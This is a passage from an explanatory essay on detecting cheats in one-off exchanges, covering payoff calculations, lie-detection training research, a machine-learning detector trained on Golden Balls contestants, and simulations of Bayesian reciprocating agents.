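| Sparks and colleagues, study 3, balanced judge | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Small talk, viewers told afterwards | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 1.24 |
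| Online raters, all four groups together | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.19 | −0.09 | 1.48 |
| Accepting everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 2.96 |

Defectors do better than cooperators in every row. Cooperators would earn slightly more by accepting everyone than by using the best of these judgements, because two thirds of strangers are honest and careful judges turn many of them away. But accepting everyone gives defectors their largest gain. If only 53 percent of strangers were honest, the share found on television, a balanced judge with the pooled accuracy would lose 0.18 per meeting, while defectors would gain 0.59.

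Being stricter about which strangers to accept helps cooperators a little. If they accepted 60 percent of honest strangers, they would need an odds ratio of about 6.4 to stay ahead of defectors. If they accepted only 28 percent, they would need about 3.4, but they would earn almost nothing beyond the exit payoff. The pooled ratio of 2.19 is too low to keep them ahead at any threshold. The ratio of 4.0 from study 3 would be just enough if they accepted 30 percent of honest strangers, and they would gain 0.02 per meeting.

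The caps payoffs are invented, but other reasonable assumptions lead to the same ranking. With the payoffs from Frank's experiment and an exit payoff of $1.50, a balanced judge with the pooled accuracy loses about 9 cents per meeting and a defector gains 23 cents. The formula also treats two honest people's judgements as independent, but this makes little difference. If a good conversation always convinced both of them or neither, the balanced judge in the first row would gain 0.38 instead of 0.07, still well below the defector's 0.98.

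## Do practice, feedback and machine learning improve detection?

Untrained judges are not accurate enough to keep cooperators ahead of defectors, but they might improve with practice. To learn which signs to trust, a judge has to find out how the people she judged behaved. She also needs enough examples to tell a real pattern from luck, and the signs have to stay informative long enough for her to use what she has learnt.

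Outcomes can be misleading feedback. If Bill's cap never arrives, Rose will count him as a cheat, but the post may have lost it, or Bill may have kept it only because he expected Rose to keep hers.

The number of examples matters because most signs are weak. Suppose 60 percent of cooperators and 40 percent of defectors show a certain sign, and Rose has dealt with ten of each. There is a 24 percent chance that the sign was no more common among the cooperators she met than among the defectors. If she also watches ten signs that mean nothing, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one of them will favour cooperators by four people or more, twice the gap she should expect from the real sign. With 150 people of each type, the real sign would almost never mislead her. But if defectors start copying it after she has met 50 people, she will learn to trust it after it has stopped working.

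### The feedback gap

Rose never finds out whether the strangers she refused were honest, so she can correct mistaken trust but not mistaken distrust.

Suppose she is deciding whether to trade with fast talkers. After n trades, of which k were honest, she estimates their honesty as (k + 2) / (n + 3), the rule given earlier for a cooperator. She trades as long as the estimate is above 0.6, and everyone she accepts agrees to trade.

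If only 40 percent of fast talkers are honest, she loses an average of 1.0 per trade compared with staying out. She is certain to stop eventually, on average within three trades. If 80 percent are honest, she gains an average of 1.0 per trade, but has a 43 percent chance of stopping for good. If she is cheated on the first trade, her estimate falls to 0.5 and she refuses every fast talker from then on, so nothing can raise the estimate again.

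She could close the gap by sometimes trading against her own judgement. If her estimate is 0.5, she would expect each such trade to leave her 0.5 worse off, which is a small loss if the group turns out to be honest. She would lose even less by watching how fast talkers treat other people.

PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap* describes an experiment in which participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game for money. Some participants learnt what a stranger had decided only if they had trusted that stranger, as in real life, while others always learnt it. Participants generally underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, but those who always got feedback became less cynical than those who got it only after trusting.

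*If only we knew how trustworthy we are* (Detlef Fetchenhauer and colleagues, *Psychologie Aktuell*) mentions a rival explanation for this cynicism. People may underestimate how trustworthy others are because being cheated is worse than missing a good deal. But Rose doesn't need to underestimate people to be careful, since her threshold of 0.6 already allows for that greater harm. The experiment also suggests that a lack of feedback explains at least part of the cynicism.

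People may get more feedback than their cynicism would suggest. According to *Why People Trust*, they trust strangers at unexpectedly high rates because they feel socially obliged to. Each time, they find out whether the stranger honours that trust, which they wouldn't if they acted on their cynicism.

Full feedback can correct a person's idea of how honest strangers are on average without helping her tell which ones are honest. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, tested whether it also improves detection. Participants watched 20 conversations from *Golden Balls* and estimated how likely a contestant was to steal the prize. After each guess, 159 of them learnt what the contestant had done, whatever they had predicted. They were no more accurate than participants who received no feedback.

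Twenty examples may have been too few. Participants were also poor judges of their own performance, which gave them little reason to change their method. They thought they had got 56.4 percent right, close to the true figure of 53.5 percent, but those who thought they had done well had done no better than the rest.

### Lie-detection training

Researchers have more evidence on training people to detect lies, a task that overlaps with judging whether a partner's promise is sincere. Without training, people are right about 54 percent of the time when half the statements are lies. In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of 206 studies, judges believed 61 percent of true statements and 52 percent of lies. Treating belief as acceptance gives a hit rate of 0.61, a false acceptance rate of 0.52 and an odds ratio of about 1.4.

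Experience on the job doesn't seem to help. In another meta-analysis, police officers, psychologists, judges and other professionals were right 55.5 percent of the time, no better than lay people. A lack of feedback may be one reason, since an officer who wrongly disbelieves someone may never find out.

In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2016), Hauch, Sporer and colleagues combined 30 studies that compared trained judges with untrained ones. They measured the effect of training in standard deviations of the judges' scores, so an effect of 1 would mean the average trained judge scored one standard deviation above the average untrained judge.

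| What the training used | Studies | Effect on accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on right and wrong answers | 4 | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Body language and voice | 10 | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.38) |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) |
| The content of what people say | 7 | 0.65 (0.47 to 0.84) |
| All studies | 30 | 0.33 (0.26 to 0.40) |

The average effect of training is small to medium. Judges in these studies assessed about 20 statements each. If their scores differed mainly by luck, one standard deviation would be about 11 percentage points, so training would raise accuracy from 54 percent to roughly 58 percent, or to about 61 percent if it focused on content. These gains may be overestimates, because the effect was 0.37 standard deviations in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones.

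Feedback alone had little effect, and the effect disappeared when Hauch and colleagues removed one unusually successful study. They suggest that judges who learn only whether they were right don't know which signs they should have used. Three studies that combined feedback with instruction had larger effects, from about 0.5 to 1.5. The instruction covered body language in all three studies and voice in two.

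Training people to spot lies from body language helps little, partly because body language gives few reliable clues. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs of lying, and most had no reliable connection with it. Some training programmes taught people to look for behaviour that liars show less often than honest people. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues studied a programme that teaches people to notice very brief facial expressions. They randomly assigned 90 people to this programme, a bogus one or none, and those who took the real programme did no better than the others.

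### Better judgement or more suspicion?

It matters whether training improves people's judgement or just makes them more suspicious, because more suspicious people catch more fakers but also wrongly reject more trustworthy people.

Eleven of the 30 studies reported accuracy on lies and on truths separately. Training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 and on truths by only 0.06, which is not distinguishable from zero. If judges had only become more suspicious, their accuracy on truths should have fallen, so the average suggests that they got better at telling lies from truths. But accuracy on truths rose significantly in six studies and fell significantly in three, so some trainees probably did become better at catching lies by trusting fewer people.

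The effect also depended on what the training taught. Programmes that taught signs of lying improved accuracy on lies by 0.55 and left accuracy on truths about the same. Those that taught signs of truthfulness improved accuracy on truths by 0.78 and on lies by 0.25. Hauch and colleagues warn that the second result may partly reflect a general shift towards believing statements. They cite an experiment by Masip and colleagues in which people taught useless signs of lying judged more statements to be lies, and people taught useless signs of truth judged more to be true.

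Behavioral Scientist's *Instead of Being Cynical, Try Becoming Skeptical* reports that cynics are worse than other people at identifying liars, although 85 percent of people would choose a cynic for the job.

We can roughly convert the average training effect into the payoffs from the caps example, with half of all strangers honest. If judges' scores again differ mainly by luck, the hit rate rises from 0.61 to 0.62 and the false acceptance rate falls from 0.52 to 0.46. A cooperator's average loss falls from 0.41 to 0.31 per meeting, and a defector's gain falls from 0.80 to 0.65. Trained cooperators would still do better to refuse everyone.

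The most successful kind of training teaches people that true accounts of past events tend to contain more detail and more spontaneous corrections than invented ones. It may not transfer to this game, because a promise to post a cap is about the future and neither an honest trader nor a cheat has a memory to describe. Cheats could also learn the same signs and add convincing details to their stories.

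### What a machine can learn from a game show

A computer program can train on far more examples than most people will ever study, each labelled with the correct answer. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy trained one on the roughly 20-second conversations from *Golden Balls*. Nearly all contestants say they will split the prize, but 46 percent steal it. The average prize was more than £13,000, so contestants had a strong reason to deceive each other.

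Software measured the contestants' facial expressions, head movements, gaze, and vocal pitch and loudness. The researchers also included how much contestants said, how positive their words were, whether they promised to split, their age and sex, and the size of the prize. They used data from 302 contestants to train a large set of simple decision trees that together estimate the probability of stealing, then tested it on 128 different contestants.

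The table compares its results with those of 615 human participants. The rates and payoffs are calculated from the reported errors, assuming that 54 percent of the contestants in the test also chose to split.

| Judge | Correct | h | f | Odds ratio | Cooperator's gain | Defector's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53.5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.3 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Program | 65.6% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

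Someone who always guessed "split" would be right 54 percent of the time, slightly more often than the participants were. The program beat that rule by nearly 12 percentage points. Its advantage over the participants came mainly from accepting fewer defectors, but it also accepted slightly more cooperators, so it did not do better just by rejecting more people.

Even so, cooperators who relied on the program for every stranger would only break even under the caps payoffs. To overtake defectors at the same hit rate, they would need a false acceptance rate below about 0.22. They would do better to use the program selectively. About 79 percent of the contestants it rated very likely to split did so. If a cooperator played only with people like these, and they all agreed to play, she would gain 0.95 per game.

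The program used some signs that people might misread. Contestants who used more positive language were more likely to steal, while those who made explicit, unconditional promises were less likely to. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy cite related work showing that contestants who made statements they could later defend as literally true were more likely to steal. For example, Bill could say "I'd love for us both to get new caps" without promising anything. Some cheats seem reluctant to tell an outright lie, so making a plain promise is harder for them than for an honest person.

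But the program also relied on age and the size of the prize. Age may show which groups steal more often, and the prize shows how strong the temptation is, but neither shows what a particular person intends. Some of the program's advantage may therefore come from better estimates of base rates rather than better detection. It was also tested only on the show it had learnt from. Strangers trading caps differ from contestants in age, stakes and reasons for being there, so its accuracy might not carry over to them.

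No contestant was trying to fool the program, either. If players knew what it measured, a thief could make an explicit promise and use fewer cheerful words, though he couldn't change his age. To find out how accurate the program would remain, researchers would have to tell new players about it, pay them for deceiving it, and retrain it on the results.

### Using the machine's advice

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tested whether people would use the program's predictions. In a second experiment, participants watched 20 clips. On four of the clips, some participants saw a flag marking the contestant as very likely or very unlikely to steal. Three out of four flags were correct, though the participants did not know this.

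| When participants saw the flag | Correct when the flag predicted splitting | Correct when the flag predicted stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.7% | 40.7% |
| After the clip | 62.6% | 46.9% |
| Before the clip | 66.6% | 60.9% |

The advice helped mostly when people saw it before watching the clip and the program had flagged the contestant. People who had already watched the clip tended to rely on their own opinion. Even those who saw the flags first would have done better by always following them, since they would then have been right about 75 percent of the flagged contestants.

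### Is conduct harder to fake than appearance?

A judge can also ignore faces and words and look at how people behave. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, simulated agents that infer one another's preferences from their choices. Their main agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values its own payoff and also its partner's, but only to the extent that it believes the partner follows the same rule. If b is that belief, the agent tries to maximise

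own payoff + b × partner's payoff.

Suppose agents take turns deciding whether to pay 1 to give the other 3. A reciprocator gives when 3b is greater than 1, where b is the probability it assigns to its partner also being a reciprocator, so b must be above one third. It starts with b at 0.5 and splits the remaining probability equally between a selfish partner and one who is generous to everyone. It also allows for occasional mistakes, here at a rate of 2.5 percent. If the partner's first choice is to give nothing, the reciprocator raises its estimate that the partner is selfish from 25 to 96 percent. If the partner gives, the estimate falls to less than half a percent.

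In the evolutionary simulations, games varied in payoffs and number of options, so agents couldn't follow a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat. Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs played at least three private games. With nine games, they stayed ahead of selfish agents at error rates of up to almost 30 percent. When pairs met only once, reciprocators could still succeed if others saw enough of each agent's actions. If observers misperceived 7.5 percent or more of these actions, selfish agents won.

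Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a reciprocator's conduct is a sign that "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it". To look generous, a selfish agent has to give something away. In nine rounds of the example, two honest agents each end up with 18. An agent that gives eight times and then keeps the last gift ends up with 19, and its victim with 15. The faker gains very little by its betrayal, and the victim still does far better than if it had refused to deal with the faker.

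Imitation can require less sacrifice than that, however. Under the same assumptions, a reciprocator that sees a gift followed by a refusal returns to its starting beliefs, because it treats the refusal as a probable mistake. A selfish agent could therefore give every other time and keep receiving gifts. Over two rounds it would gain 5, compared with 4 for an honest agent, and its victim would gain 1. A reciprocator that knew of this strategy could learn to recognise it. In the simulations, reciprocators start with a list of the types they may meet, so their task is easier than it would be for someone facing a new kind of faker.

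A faker can also wait for a larger deal before betraying its partner. If the ninth gift in the example were ten times as large, the faker would end up with 46 and its partner with 6, whereas the faker would get 36 by staying honest. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested reciprocators against extortionate strategies and many simple ones, but they don't describe an opponent that builds trust over many rounds and then betrays it. They suggest that AI systems could use similar inferences to decide whom to cooperate with, but such systems would also need to withstand that kind of opponent.

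Judging people by their conduct gives less protection when strangers meet only once. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that someone who only looks like a cooperator would be found out after defecting a few times, but Rose has only one cap to lose, so she has to judge Bill by how he treats other people, for example whether he returns a dropped purse. A cheat who expected to gain 5 from her trust would find it worthwhile to return a purse with 1 in it. If the purse contained 10, he would do better to keep the money, unless he expected several people like Rose to be watching.
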